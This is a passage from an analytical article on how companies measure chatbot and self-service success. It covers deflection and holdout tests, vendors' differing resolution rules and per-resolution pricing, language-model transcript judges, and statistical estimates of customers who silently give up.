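| Contacts per 1,000 customers | 52 | 60 |

The article avoided 400 contacts. If contacts arrive independently, chance could plausibly move this figure by about 150 in either direction, so the company can be confident that the article helped and that it avoided far fewer than 9,500 contacts.

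Without the half of customers who couldn't see the article, an analyst might compare readers with non-readers. Six percent of the readers made contact, against 5 percent of the 40,000 customers who could see the article and didn't read it. The article would appear to cause contacts, but readers were more likely to have a problem in the first place. Customers also differ in their habits. *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services* (2012) finds that they fall broadly into "web seekers" and "web avoiders". An article can do little to reduce calls from people who avoid the web, and its readers may include many people who seldom call.

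A company running such a test has several choices to get right:

- It should assign customers, not sessions. Otherwise the same person may see the article on Monday and not on Tuesday.
- It should count contacts in every channel. A fall in tickets is no saving if customers telephone instead.
- It should keep counting after the launch. At Campbell and Frei's bank, calls to staff more than doubled in the month of enrolment, partly because customers needed help setting up access. Active users' calls were then about 24 percent above the level expected from the matched customers in the first three months, and about 4 percent above it in months ten to twelve.
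- It needs enough customers. A common rule of thumb puts the size of each group at 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average share of customers who make contact and d the difference to be detected. A fall from 6 to 5.2 percent needs about 13,000 customers in each group.

Small services can't easily meet the last condition. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) describes a randomised comparison of two support bots for Microsoft's developers, where traffic was 5 to 20 cases a week. A test at that volume must run for a long time to detect anything but a large effect.

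Hiding a public help page is also difficult, since customers can find copies through a search engine. The company can instead show the suggested article to a random half of the people who start a help request. This measures only the effect of the suggestion, but it takes little effort, and everyone can still submit the request.

If a holdout group is impossible, the next best measure is total contacts per customer before and after the change. Dividing by customers prevents growth in the customer base from looking like a failure of self-service. The comparison can still mislead because other things change at the same time, as they did for the Postal Service during the pandemic in spring 2020. Introducing the tool in one region after another helps, since the regions that don't have it yet show what would have happened without it. Even someone who tracks only total call volume can notice when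 promised savings fail to appear, as the staff union did at the Australian bank that planned to replace jobs with a voice bot.

A real fall in contacts doesn't show that customers solved their problems. HKUST (2017), introducing research on the US Do Not Call Registry, notes that when a service moves online, some customers cope at a cost and others may be shut out. Shut-out customers stop calling too, and a holdout test would correctly count their calls as avoided. The company therefore also has to ask customers in both test groups whether they solved their problems.

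### Needs that nobody would have phoned about

The best argument for counting self-service use generously is that much of its value doesn't come from preventing calls. Of the 9,000 readers in the example who would never have phoned, perhaps 6,000 found what they wanted. Without the article, they would have lived with the problem or spent an evening working it out. That benefit could easily be worth more than the 400 contacts avoided, and a holdout test that counts only contacts would not measure it.

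The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Measuring Self-Service Success* argues against using deflection as the main measure, because customers who solve a problem themselves don't always intend to open a case if they fail. It adds that good self-service makes other figures look worse. Once customers can look up known problems, representatives receive mostly new ones, which take longer and cost more per case.

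The Consortium for Service Innovation's *015 Executive Overview* calls it "scary to imagine" what would happen if a company turned self-service off. The call centre would have reason to worry only if many self-service users then called. If most of them never intended to open a case, the loss would fall mainly on the customers.

Campbell and Frei's study of a bank suggests that such use can also benefit the company. In about 90 percent of the bank's online transactions, customers were looking at their accounts, mostly for things they would not have visited a branch to do. Customers who used online banking more were more likely to still be with the bank one, two and three years later. The relationship held when Campbell and Frei used the availability of fast internet in a customer's area to correct for the possibility that loyal customers were more inclined to bank online. A bank that judged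 the service only by avoided contacts would have seen higher costs and missed the benefit to retention.

This is a good reason to provide self-service, but the readers shouldn't be counted as deflected callers. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Measuring the Shift Left of Your Digital Transformation* observes that banks don't report cash-machine withdrawals as "teller deflections", and proposes counting the issues resolved in each channel. The Consortium's *30 Self Service Measures* separates the demand that self-service satisfies from the part that would otherwise have reached staff. The invented article would have helped about 6,400 readers and avoided 400 contacts, assuming the avoided contacts all came from people who found their answer. Only the 400 avoided contacts would justify employing fewer representatives, though the 6,400 readers helped would justify writing more articles.

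## How chatbot software decides that a conversation is resolved

Suppliers of support software have begun to report a resolution rate instead of containment or deflection. Gulrajani reports in *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* that Zendesk, a help-desk software company, argued at its 2026 conference that deflection should no longer be the main measure of AI in customer service. Zendesk also warns in its marketing that a bot that answers thousands of people without solving their problems is "scaling false success quickly", and that suppliers' definitions of resolution vary "wildly".

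Chatbot software can only calculate a resolution rate from what it can record, such as a transfer, a period of silence, a click, a completed transaction or the text of the conversation. The choice of signal determines which failures count as successes. Many suppliers now charge per resolution, so the choice also affects what their clients pay.

### No transfer, then silence

The loosest rule, which is equivalent to containment, counts every conversation that doesn't end in escalation. In its November 2025 documentation, Zendesk calls these conversations deflected, even if the last thing the customer saw was the default reply, which the bot sends when it hasn't understood. A stricter count, "AI agent-handled", requires a meaningful request, no attempt at escalation and a last message that the bot understood. Zendesk warns that even this count can include visitors who dropped off or were unhappy.

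Most suppliers' software now waits after giving an answer and records a resolution if the customer writes nothing more. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the software company Intercom counts a resolution by its AI agent, Fin, as confirmed when the customer sends a reply such as "Ok thanks", and as assumed when the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Sher states that Intercom counts an assumed resolution, and charges for it, even when a frustrated customer just leaves after an answer.

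In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a Salesforce executive explains a similar rule for the company's Agentforce Help Agent. The conversation must have at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the customer must not have gone on to a representative. Salesforce also counts a conversation as resolved if it ends with explicitly positive feedback, or if the customer gives no feedback and the session times out.

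The waiting periods range from minutes to days:

| Product | Definition as of | Silence needed | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Help Agent, voice | August 2026 | 10 minutes | Resolution |
| Salesforce Help Agent, chat | August 2026 | 2 hours | Resolution |
| Fin on another supplier's help desk | September 2026 | 24 hours | Assumed resolution |
| Zendesk | May 2026 | 72 hours, then a language model reads the text | Verified or contained resolution |

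The customer with the missing parcel phoned the morning after her chat. Salesforce's two-hour window would have closed before she rang. Fin's 24-hour window would still have been open, but Intercom cancels an assumed resolution only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so her phone call would not have cancelled it.

Intercom also treats a customer's silence differently depending on when it comes. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom records the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it. This exception is sensible, but it means that when a customer gives up, the chatbot is credited with a resolution if it guessed at an answer but not if it asked what she meant.

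### Surveys, clicks and thank-yous

A chatbot can also ask whether it helped. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots and AI agents, a scripted conversation can end with this question. A June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* calls the session "resolved confirmed" if the user confirms success, and "resolved implied" if "the user lets the session time out without providing a confirmation". For agents that plan their own steps, a session is "resolved implied" if it times out while no plan is waiting for the user's input.

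The dashboard counts a conversation as "Resolved" if the user either clicks yes when asked whether the chatbot helped or ignores the question, and it shows the two counts separately in a side panel. If 1,000 people are asked, and 40 click yes, 20 click no and 940 ignore the question, the resolution rate is 98 percent, although a third of those who answered said that the chatbot had not helped.

A company that counts only the clicked "yes" avoids this, but it can still record failures as successes. The customer may confirm a refund that never arrives, or click "yes" out of politeness. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through. The customer thanked the person or software helping, which Intercom's rule would accept as confirmation, and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5 as "too convoluted".

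The larger problem with counting only confirmations is that most satisfied people don't bother to confirm. In bosbeest's 2025 thread on Intercom's user forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one participant presents it as a good result that confirmed resolutions rose from 15 percent to almost 30 percent after Fin generated its own snippets from past conversations.

Some rules count a click on a help article instead. Under the pricing plan that Zendesk introduced in August 2024, its older web chat window recorded an automated resolution when a customer opened a suggested article and didn't then start a live chat, send a form, ask for a callback or say they still needed help. Like other deflection counts, this one included customers the article didn't help.

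### Completed transactions

If the chatbot can issue a refund or book an appointment, the company's records contain evidence of the outcome that doesn't depend on the customer confirming it. Microsoft lets the developer of a tool set the outcome of a session in the tool's code, for example to "ResolvedConfirmed". A developer can have the software record a confirmed success when the refund goes through, without asking the customer.

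Whether a tool's result is better evidence than a customer's thank-you depends on what the tool checks. A refund recorded in the payment ledger is good evidence that the customer got a refund. A message that the refund tool ran without an error is weaker evidence, because the tool may have refunded the wrong order. Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* defines "success rate" in the weaker way, as the share of interactions that included actions and "completed without errors". It lists a separate "task resolution rate", for which an automated detector decides whether the session fully resolved the task.

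Suppliers may also count a process as complete when the customer's problem is still open. Intercom charges $0.99 for a "procedure handoff", in which Fin carries out the steps the client configured and then passes the customer to a representative. That may be worth paying for, since the representative has less left to do, but Intercom calls it an "outcome", not a resolution. Rules that count completed transactions also don't cover a customer who only wants to know where her parcel is.

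### A language model reads the transcript

After its 72 hours of silence, Zendesk also has a language model read the conversation "to confirm that the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved". If the conversation passes, Zendesk records a verified resolution and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a contained resolution and doesn't charge. According to a version of Zendesk's documentation from October 2025, clients can also open a conversation that passed and read an explanation of why.

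A model that reads the transcript can catch failures that an inactivity timer misses. The transcript shows the mistake when a customer asks where her parcel is and the chatbot explains how to buy stamps. It also shows the complaint when a customer writes "that's no use" and leaves. But it doesn't show that a parcel the carrier promised for Tuesday never came, or that the customer phoned the next day.

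Zendesk has since made the check less visible in its headline figure. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives two formulas for the automated resolution rate. With "all conversations" standing for the sum of its four categories, they are:

before 18 May 2026: verified / all conversations

since 18 May 2026: (contained + verified) / all conversations

Conversations that fail the check now raise the rate. Zendesk told clients that they might see an increase, and said the old categories missed some of the value of its AI agents. It also reclassified up to two years of past conversations, so a client's dashboard may no longer match a report printed in April. The dashboard shows the two kinds of resolution separately, so clients can still calculate the old rate.

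#### How often the models are right

Zendesk's description of the check doesn't include an error rate. The closest published evidence comes from two studies at Dimension Labs, which has an interest in good results because its platform uses language models to score customer conversations.

Potteiger had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform and estimate each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The conversations took place through Intercom's software between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers had rated 3,911 of them, or 5.55 percent, and the model did not see those ratings. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the customers' ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

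When Potteiger reduced both scales to favourable and unfavourable, model and customer agreed 91 percent of the time. That sounds high, but about 91 percent of the ratings were favourable, so a program that approved every conversation without reading it would have done as well. The error rates that Potteiger reports imply roughly these numbers:

| | Customer gave 1 to 3 | Customer gave 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
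| Model judged the customer dissatisfied | 110 | 106 |
| Model judged the customer satisfied | 245 | 3,450 |

The model missed about seven in ten dissatisfied customers. Had the platform counted only the conversations that the model rated satisfactory, the share of dissatisfied customers among its "successes" would have fallen modestly, from 9.1 to 6.6 percent. Labels for the customer's tone, which many dashboards use, did worse. Only 29 percent of the conversations they flagged as negative had low ratings, compared with 51 percent for the satisfaction estimate. Intercom's recommended safeguard of escalating when Fin detects frustration has a similar limit, because a customer can give up without sounding frustrated.

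Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, came closer to measuring resolution by having GPT-4.1 score the outcome separately. They used 8,880 chats and phone calls to a consumer-goods company. The outcome score had a correlation of about 0.65 with customers' ratings, higher than in the fundraising study. But the model's scores for the outcome, the handling and the overall experience were even more strongly correlated with one another, at 0.84 to 0.94. It is therefore doubtful that the model judged whether the problem was solved separately from whether the conversation was pleasant. In 83 of about 385 comparable chats, its overall score differed from the customer's by at least two points.

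The same study gives a reason not to treat a customer's silence as success. About 6 percent of the contacts had a rating. Those contacts averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the model's estimated average for all contacts was 2.91. If that estimate is roughly right, customers whose silence suppliers count as success are less satisfied on average than those who answer surveys. However, the size of the gap depends on the model's scores, which are often wrong for individual customers.

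Neither study checks the model's judgements against a record of what happened afterwards. A customer may give a 1 after the company correctly refuses a refund, or a 5 after believing a false promise. The model's apparent mistakes could therefore include correct judgements about resolution, and its apparent successes could include wrong ones.

Models agree better with human readers than with customers, at least about tone. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues compared a language model's labels for customer sentiment with those of human annotators in 500 chats and found 87 percent agreement. In one disagreement, the model labelled a customer neutral because she said "Hello" before complaining that she couldn't use a discount. An auditor who reads transcripts is a useful check on errors like that. But neither the auditor nor the model can tell from a transcript whether a parcel arrived,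 so high agreement between them is weak evidence that the customer's problem was solved.

### One hundred conversations under four rules

Suppose a parcel firm's chatbot has 100 conversations in a day, and somebody later finds out what became of every customer:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Customer says the answer helped, and it did | 14 |
| Customer says the answer helped, but the problem comes back | 4 |
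| Customer gets an answer and leaves silently, problem solved | 26 |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves silently, problem not solved | 22 |
| Customer leaves while the chatbot is waiting for a reply | 9 |
| Customer goes on to a representative | 25 |

The chatbot solved 40 problems. This calculation assumes that a model judging the conversations counts one as resolved whenever the customer said the answer helped, and misjudges the silent customers' conversations at the error rates in the fundraising study. The model then rejects 7 of the 22 unsolved conversations and 1 of the 26 solved ones.

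| Rule | Resolution rate | Problems solved among those counted |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 75% | 40 of 75 |
| Customer says it helped, or stays silent after an answer | 66% | 40 of 66 |
| The same, if a model also approves the transcript | 58% | 39 of 58 |
| Customer says it helped | 18% | 14 of 18 |

Each of the four rates comes from faithfully applying a written rule to the same day's work, yet the highest is more than four times the lowest. The three higher rates overstate what the chatbot accomplished, while the lowest understates it by more than half, though the conversations it counts are more likely to be real successes. The firm would report 58 percent under Zendesk's old formula and 66 percent under the new one, if the nine unanswered questions count as neither kind of resolution.

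Rates can also differ because suppliers divide by different totals. Zendesk's total includes conversations that contained only small talk or system replies. Microsoft leaves out "unengaged" sessions, in which the user never triggered a substantive topic or plan, and this raises the rate by making the denominator smaller.

Published figures are hard to compare for the same reasons. In its 2026 launch statement for the Help Agent, Salesforce says Agentforce resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on Salesforce's own help site. On an earlier page about the same site after one million requests, Tableau, a Salesforce company, reports both "more than 85%" resolved autonomously and a resolution rate of nearly 80 percent. The service may have received harder questions over time, or Salesforce may have changed how it counts resolutions, so a reader can't tell without the definitions whether performance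 fell.

### Paying per resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution by Fin in chat or email. Salesforce charges $2 for one by the Help Agent, and its *Agentforce Pricing* lists the same amount for a whole conversation under another plan. Paying per resolution moves some risk to the supplier, which earns nothing from a conversation that ends with a representative. But if a customer's silence counts as a resolution, the client still pays for conversations in which the customer gave up.

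In the invented example, Intercom's rule produces 66 charges, which total $65.34, or $1.63 per solved problem. Of that total, $25.74 is for the 26 conversations that solved nothing. Salesforce's rule makes no exception for a customer who leaves while the chatbot is waiting for a reply, provided there were two turns, so it would produce up to 75 charges. These would total $150, or $3.75 per solved problem, which is still less than the $200 owed if every conversation were charged at $2. The client must also pay representatives to take the calls if customers with unsolved problems telephone.

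Salesforce's launch statement says that if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy, there is no charge", which is a broader promise than the rule. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". The client therefore avoids the $2 charge for an unhappy customer only if she says that she is unhappy.

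Disputes tend to be about the rule and its exceptions. In the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), one of Intercom's clients complained in February 2025 that it had paid for assumed resolutions even when its own staff had seen that Fin's answer was wrong and stepped in before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom said at an event in May that a reply from a client's staff would cancel the charge, but when the client asked it to apply this, Intercom wrote that the statement had been a mistake and that only the customer's own request for help cancels the charge. Sher's page still gives this rule in 2026. It also says that if a customer asks for a person but goes quiet after the chatbot collects their details, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, even though the same page promises clients that they will not pay if a customer explicitly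 asks for a human at any point.

For disputes about the Help Agent, Salesforce offers a report with session counts, resolution figures and full transcripts. The report can show whether the rule was applied correctly, but a correct count doesn't establish that customers got help. In July 2026, Mansfield, of the negotiation consultancy UpperEdge, advised buyers to have the order form define a resolution, give examples, and specify reports for checking the bill and remedies for a wrong count. Constellation Research also expects haggling over definitions in *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*.

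A supplier paid per resolution gains a little from every silent failure, at least for a while, but it still has reasons to check quality. Clients can read the transcripts, notice if their representatives are as busy as before, and leave. A supplier with thousands of clients has more to lose from a reputation for padding bills than from a few uncounted resolutions. Intercom writes that "trust is the currency of AI" and that pricing has to feel fair. Zendesk gives up revenue on every conversation that fails its check, so it counts resolutions more strictly for billing than on its dashboard.

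These reasons are strongest where the client can see the failure, and weakest where a customer leaves politely and never complains. A supplier that does its own checking also has a conflict of interest in those cases. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk describes its check as independent, but Zendesk owns the evaluation model and can charge for each conversation the model passes. A client can reduce the problem by phoning a random sample of the customers whose conversations it was charged for, or by looking up what happened to their parcels.

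Intercom defines a resolution more strictly in its educational material than in its billing. An April 2026 version of its *Autonomous Resolution* defines the term as a completed request in which the AI agent, among other things, "confirms resolution with the customer". If Intercom billed by that definition, the firm in the example would pay for at most 18 resolutions, and Intercom would probably have to charge much more for each.

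### Sorting the outcomes

A single rate, however strict, counts a planned transfer the same way as a customer giving up on a useless chatbot. Manning's *Planning for improvement*, which summarises a chapter of the book *Effective Conversational AI*, proposes a finer set of outcomes. It counts automated resolutions and intentional transfers as successes, and abandoned conversations and escalations, by the customer or by the bot, as failures. A separate group, "chatbot not wanted", covers people who immediately disconnect or ask for a representative.

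Copilot Studio similarly separates intended transfers to staff from unintended ones. In Microsoft's example of an intended transfer, a customer wants to send more than $25,000 to a third party, which a business rule allows only staff to handle. A transfer after three failed attempts at a task is unintended. Microsoft separately counts transfers that the user requested. A manager can then try to reduce unintended transfers without discouraging those the company wants.

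The categories must not overlap, or their shares can add up to more than 100 percent. In a fictional example on Salesforce's training page, an analyst's dashboard shows 38 percent deflection, 42 percent escalation and 27 percent abandonment, a total of 107 percent. The page first defines deflection as the share of sessions that ended without escalation, which would make it 58 percent here. It later describes deflected sessions as those that ended at the user's request.

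Silent customers are the hardest to place, since the book's scheme needs to know whether they belong under automated resolution or abandonment. Zendesk offers clients a state called "informed", for conversations in which the AI agent gave guidance, apart from "resolved" and "unresolved". A category of this kind lets the parcel firm report its day without guessing:

| Outcome | Conversations |
|---|---|
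| Customer says the answer helped | 18 |
| Customer gets an answer, then silence | 48 |
| Customer leaves before getting an answer | 9 |
| Intentional transfer | 7 |
| Escalation after a failure | 13 |
| Chatbot not wanted | 5 |

The firm's success rate, including intentional transfers, is 73 percent if it counts all 48 silent customers as served and 25 percent if it counts them all as lost. The true rate in the example is 47 percent. The firm can narrow the range by following up with a sample of the silent customers or estimating statistically how many gave up. It can also break the group down by the last step each customer reached, as the book recommends and as Peterson and Suhm did for phone menus.

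## How to estimate how many customers gave up

Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, each open a chat with a phone company and type "How do I change my billing address?" while they wait for a representative. Ana keeps the window open. Ten minutes later a representative sends her a link, and she changes the address without writing back. Ben loses patience after six minutes and puts his phone away without closing the chat, and a representative later sends him the same link. The representative asks each customer twice whether they need anything else. Neither replies, and the software closes both conversations after two hours.

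The two logs are identical, and a million more like them wouldn't tell the company how many of its silent customers are like Ben. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit many different answers equally well, however much of it there is. Let k be the share of conversations in which the customer visibly left, u the share that end ambiguously, and s the unknown share of ambiguous conversations in which the customer gave up. Then

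share who gave up = k + s × u

The log gives k and u, but s could be anything from 0 to 1. To estimate s, a company needs evidence that differs between Ana and Ben. It can look at the words in the chat, the time they spent or what they did afterwards, or it can ask them.

### Reading the words

Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied customers like Ana and Ben, who were queueing for human representatives rather than talking to bots. The paper defines silent abandonment as leaving the queue without closing the chat, so the software later assigns a representative to someone who has gone.

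Castellanos and colleagues began with records from 17 companies, the largest of which handled more than 740,000 conversations a month. Customers visibly left the queue in 0.1 to 10.1 percent of conversations. In another 3 to 70 percent (22 percent on average), customers wrote something while waiting and nothing afterwards, so timestamps and message counts could not show whether they were still there when the answer came. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, all companies count these customers as served.

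They then closely examined one US telecommunications company, which had about 332,000 conversations in May 2017. Its k was 5.1 percent and its u was 24.4 percent, so between 5.1 and 29.5 percent of customers could have abandoned the queue. They estimated s as follows.

1. They read a random sample of 650 ambiguous conversations and judged that 308 customers had abandoned the queue and 342 had received service.
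2. They picked the 50 words from representatives and the 50 from customers that were most informative about this judgement, and added data such as the waiting time.
3. They trained several kinds of classifier on 412 of the conversations and compared them on another 138. They chose a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a boundary between two groups.
4. They chose the threshold at which two shares had the highest sum: the share of customers who had abandoned the queue that the classifier recognised, and the same share for customers who had received service. These came to 85 and 76 percent.
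5. They checked it on the last 100 conversations, where it was right 91 percent of the time, and ran it on all the ambiguous ones.

The classifier labelled 51.8 percent of the ambiguous conversations as silent abandonment. These make up 12.6 percent of all conversations and raise total abandonment from the 5.1 percent the company knew about to 17.7 percent. Of the customers who abandoned the queue, 71.3 percent did so silently.

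These figures are probably a little high. If the classifier flags 85 percent of the customers who left and, wrongly, 24 percent of those who stayed, then

share flagged = 0.85s + 0.24(1 − s)

Setting this equal to 0.518 gives s = 0.456, which is close to the 47.4 percent in the sample that people read. Total abandonment would then be about 16 percent, and 69 percent of it would be silent. The correction would be smaller if the classifier is generally as accurate as it was on the last 100 conversations. In either case, abandonment was at least three times as high as the company thought.

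The company wouldn't need a classifier to estimate only the total. A random sample of 650 gives s to within about four percentage points, which puts total abandonment between 15.7 and 17.6 percent, provided the readers judged correctly. The classifier is useful for identifying which conversations were affected and what they cost. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that customers who had already left took up 15.3 percent of representatives' capacity, worth $5,457 per representative a year.

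Including the silent customers found by the classifier also raises the company's estimate of the average wait before customers abandoned the queue, from 7.3 minutes to 15.9. The new figure is too high, because it counts a silent customer as waiting until a representative opens the chat, and Ben left four minutes before that.

This study's estimate covers only customers who gave up while waiting in the queue. It counts customers as served if they stayed, read a useless answer and left without a word. The readers also had only the transcripts to go by, and some customers may have stayed but not noticed the representative's reply.

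The 51.8 percent figure doesn't carry over to chatbots. A bot replies within seconds, so few people leave while waiting for it, and most of the silences that might mean a customer gave up come after an answer. A company could train a similar classifier on its chatbot's transcripts, but it would first have to find out what happened to a sample of those customers.

The ambiguity partly depends on the design of the chat. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes companies where customers cannot write until a representative joins. If a customer there never writes anything, nobody can have solved her problem, so it is enough to count the conversations in which the customer wrote nothing. Silent abandonment at these companies ranged from 3 to 59 percent of conversations and made up about two-thirds of all abandonment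 on average. However, preventing customers from writing may make them less patient. At the telecommunications firm, those who wrote in the queue were willing to wait about 2.8 times as long as those who didn't.

### Timing the visit

A phone menu's log records how long each caller spent in each part of the menu, although there is no conversation to read. At the Israeli bank that Carmeli studied, callers never asked for a representative in 61.6 percent of calls. The menu let callers listen to their recent account activity. Some listened for a minute or more, and others left within seconds.

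Carmeli fitted a mixture of distributions to these durations. The method assumes that the visits come from several groups, each with its own typical length. Software then looks for the group sizes and lengths that together best reproduce the durations in the log. Carmeli used six lognormal distributions, which are curves with a peak at short times and a long tail of longer ones:

| Share of visits | Average duration | Standard deviation |
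|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 2.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 5.2% | 4.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 39.1% | 23.5 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| 26.0% | 53.4 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| 11.8% | 57.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 9.7% | 95.9 seconds | 31.0 seconds |

Hardly anyone can hear a list of transactions in four seconds. If the two short groups are failures, 13.4 percent of visits failed. Carmeli seems to have counted them as failures, because a later example in the same talk uses a success probability of 0.87 for the service and an average of three seconds for a failed visit, which match the figures for the two short groups. The other success probabilities in that example range from 0.6 for transfers between accounts to 0.915 for credit-card vouchers.

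The fitted curves also give the probability that a single visit belongs to one of the two short groups. This is the combined height of the two short groups' curves at that visit's length, divided by the combined height of all six curves, with each curve weighted by the size of its group. The probability is about 96 percent for a five-second visit, 45 percent for seven seconds and 2 percent for ten.

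Carmeli, Mandelbaum and Caspi later used a mixture of this kind in a 2019 working paper. According to Castellanos and colleagues, they combined it with knowledge of how the phone menu was built and estimated that 17 percent of customers abandoned the menu.

Durations can only reveal callers who left too early to have heard anything. The customer with the missing parcel listened to the whole readout, so a mixture would count her as a success. It could also wrongly count a caller as a failure if she only wanted to know whether her salary had arrived, heard that in the first five seconds and hung up satisfied. The group at 2.3 seconds may reflect a technical event, such as a failed lookup or a keypress that skips the recording, because people don't usually lose patience within a fifth of a second of one another. If so, 8.2 of the 13.4 points have little to do with patience. A caller who leaves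 one service may also go on to another in the same menu, so a failed visit to one service doesn't necessarily mean a failed call.

Tracing calls from start to finish can give a much worse result. Carmeli cites work by Suhm and Peterson that did this and found that 30 percent of callers completed their call in the menu, but only 1.6 percent did so successfully. They studied a different call centre with a different menu, so their result doesn't show that 17 percent is wrong. But they could compare what callers wanted with what they got, which can't be done from a duration alone.

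### Waiting for customers to come back

A customer whose problem is unsolved may try again, so call centres use repeat contacts to estimate first contact resolution, the share of problems solved in a single contact. They choose a window, such as seven days, and count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't get in touch about it again within that time.

The result depends heavily on the window for counting repeat contacts. For the old scripted bot, Stoianov and colleagues' counts imply a first contact resolution of 74 percent with a one-day window and 57 percent with a five-day window.

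A longer window catches more failures, but also more customers who return for another reason. Suppose a phone menu contains 1,000 calls and solves 700 of them, and the company can match phone numbers but doesn't know what each call was about.

| Window | Unsolved callers who ring again | Solved callers who ring about something else | Estimated first contact resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | 7 | 93.3% |
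| 3 days | 95 | 20 | 88.5% |
| 7 days | 115 | 45 | 84.0% |
| 30 days | 120 | 180 | 70.0% |

The 30-day window gives the correct rate only because two errors happen to cancel out. It misses 180 callers whose problems were never solved and wrongly includes 180 whose problems were solved. If the company learned to recognise unrelated calls, its estimate would rise to 88 percent and become less accurate.

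The 180 missing callers belong to three groups. Some switch channels, like the customer who used the chatbot in the evening and telephoned the next morning. A company can find them if it links its records across channels. Others switch to a competitor, and the rest stop trying. No window is long enough to count these last two groups, though they include the customers the company served worst.

Matching is also incomplete for telephone calls. Siddiqui and Perera estimated how often a bank's customers called again within 24 hours, but could use only the half of calls in which the caller was identified. Callers who enter an account number may have different problems from those who don't, so the repeat-call rate for identified callers may not apply to the rest.

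How many people return also depends on whether they have an alternative. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines call centres for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where callers abandoned 54.5 percent of calls on average. Most of them soon rang again. Erlang-A, a common queueing model, treats callers who hang up as never returning, so abandonment appears to reduce the load on a call centre, but much of the load at the SNAP centres came back. People who need food aid can't apply elsewhere, so a low repeat rate would be more reassuring at a SNAP centre than at a shop, whose customers can go to a competitor. Some SNAP callers also rang again after completed service, so a second call doesn't prove that the first one failed.

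If a company knows what share of unsuccessful customers call back, it can use the number who do to estimate how many gave up. In the invented example, 120 of the 300 callers whose problems weren't solved ring again, or 40 percent, and dividing 120 by 0.4 gives the full 300. But the company has to learn the 40 percent from another source, and the share may change. If holding times double, fewer people will try again, so the repeat rate will fall even though more customers are giving up.

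### Asking customers

A survey can reach customers who never came back, but only if the company asks them. The Postal Service's menu survey, for example, left out callers who hung up halfway. A chatbot that asks "Did this help?" at the end of a conversation also misses anyone who closed the window earlier.

The customers who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 36 percent of contained callers gave up and the rest were satisfied. If 2 percent of the satisfied callers answer and 1 percent of those who gave up, only 22 percent of respondents will report an unsolved problem. If the response rates are reversed, 53 percent will. Nobody can tell which case applies from the survey results alone, and sending ten times as many invitations would reduce the random error but not this bias.

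When few customers answer a survey, the results leave a wide range of possible values for the share with unsolved problems. In the two studies at Dimension Labs, about 6 percent of conversations had a rating. Suppose 6 percent of customers answer a survey, and 30 percent of those who answer say their problem is unsolved. They make up 1.8 percent of all customers, and the 94 percent who didn't answer could have had any outcome. Without an assumption about that 94 percent, the share of all customers with unsolved problems could be anywhere from 1.8 to 95.8 percent.

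The width of this range equals the share of customers who don't answer. A company therefore learns more by trying hard to reach each of a few hundred randomly chosen customers than by emailing everybody. If 80 percent of the sample answers, the range is 20 points wide, plus the sampling error.

The timing of the question matters too. Right after a chat, the customer can only say whether she believes her parcel will come on Tuesday. On Wednesday she will know whether it came, but she may have forgotten why she closed the chat. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a study of web search, addressed this problem by combining a retrospective survey with questions to people at the moment they abandoned a search. It found that one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Customer surveys should also offer an answer for such cases, such as closing a chat because a train has arrived.

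### When leaving means success

Call centres tend to count a customer's silence as success, but search analysts long took it as a sign of dissatisfaction, generally speaking, when somebody typed a query and clicked on none of the results. That became less plausible as search engines began to show weather reports, exchange rates and sports scores on the results page itself. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page meets the user's need without a click or another query.

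Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, sampled queries after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. This excluded people who were dissatisfied and reworded their query, which Abualsaud, in *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, describes as a frequent result of bad abandonment. They had no way of knowing what the remaining users had wanted or whether they had found it. So they judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it, counting doubtful cases as yes. This gave an upper limit for good abandonment:

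| Country | Mobile searches | Computer searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues then looked at the results pages that Google returned for these queries. The page clearly or possibly contained the answer for an average of 70 percent of the answerable mobile queries and 56 percent of those from computers. They knew that the answer was probably on these pages, but not whether the user had seen it.

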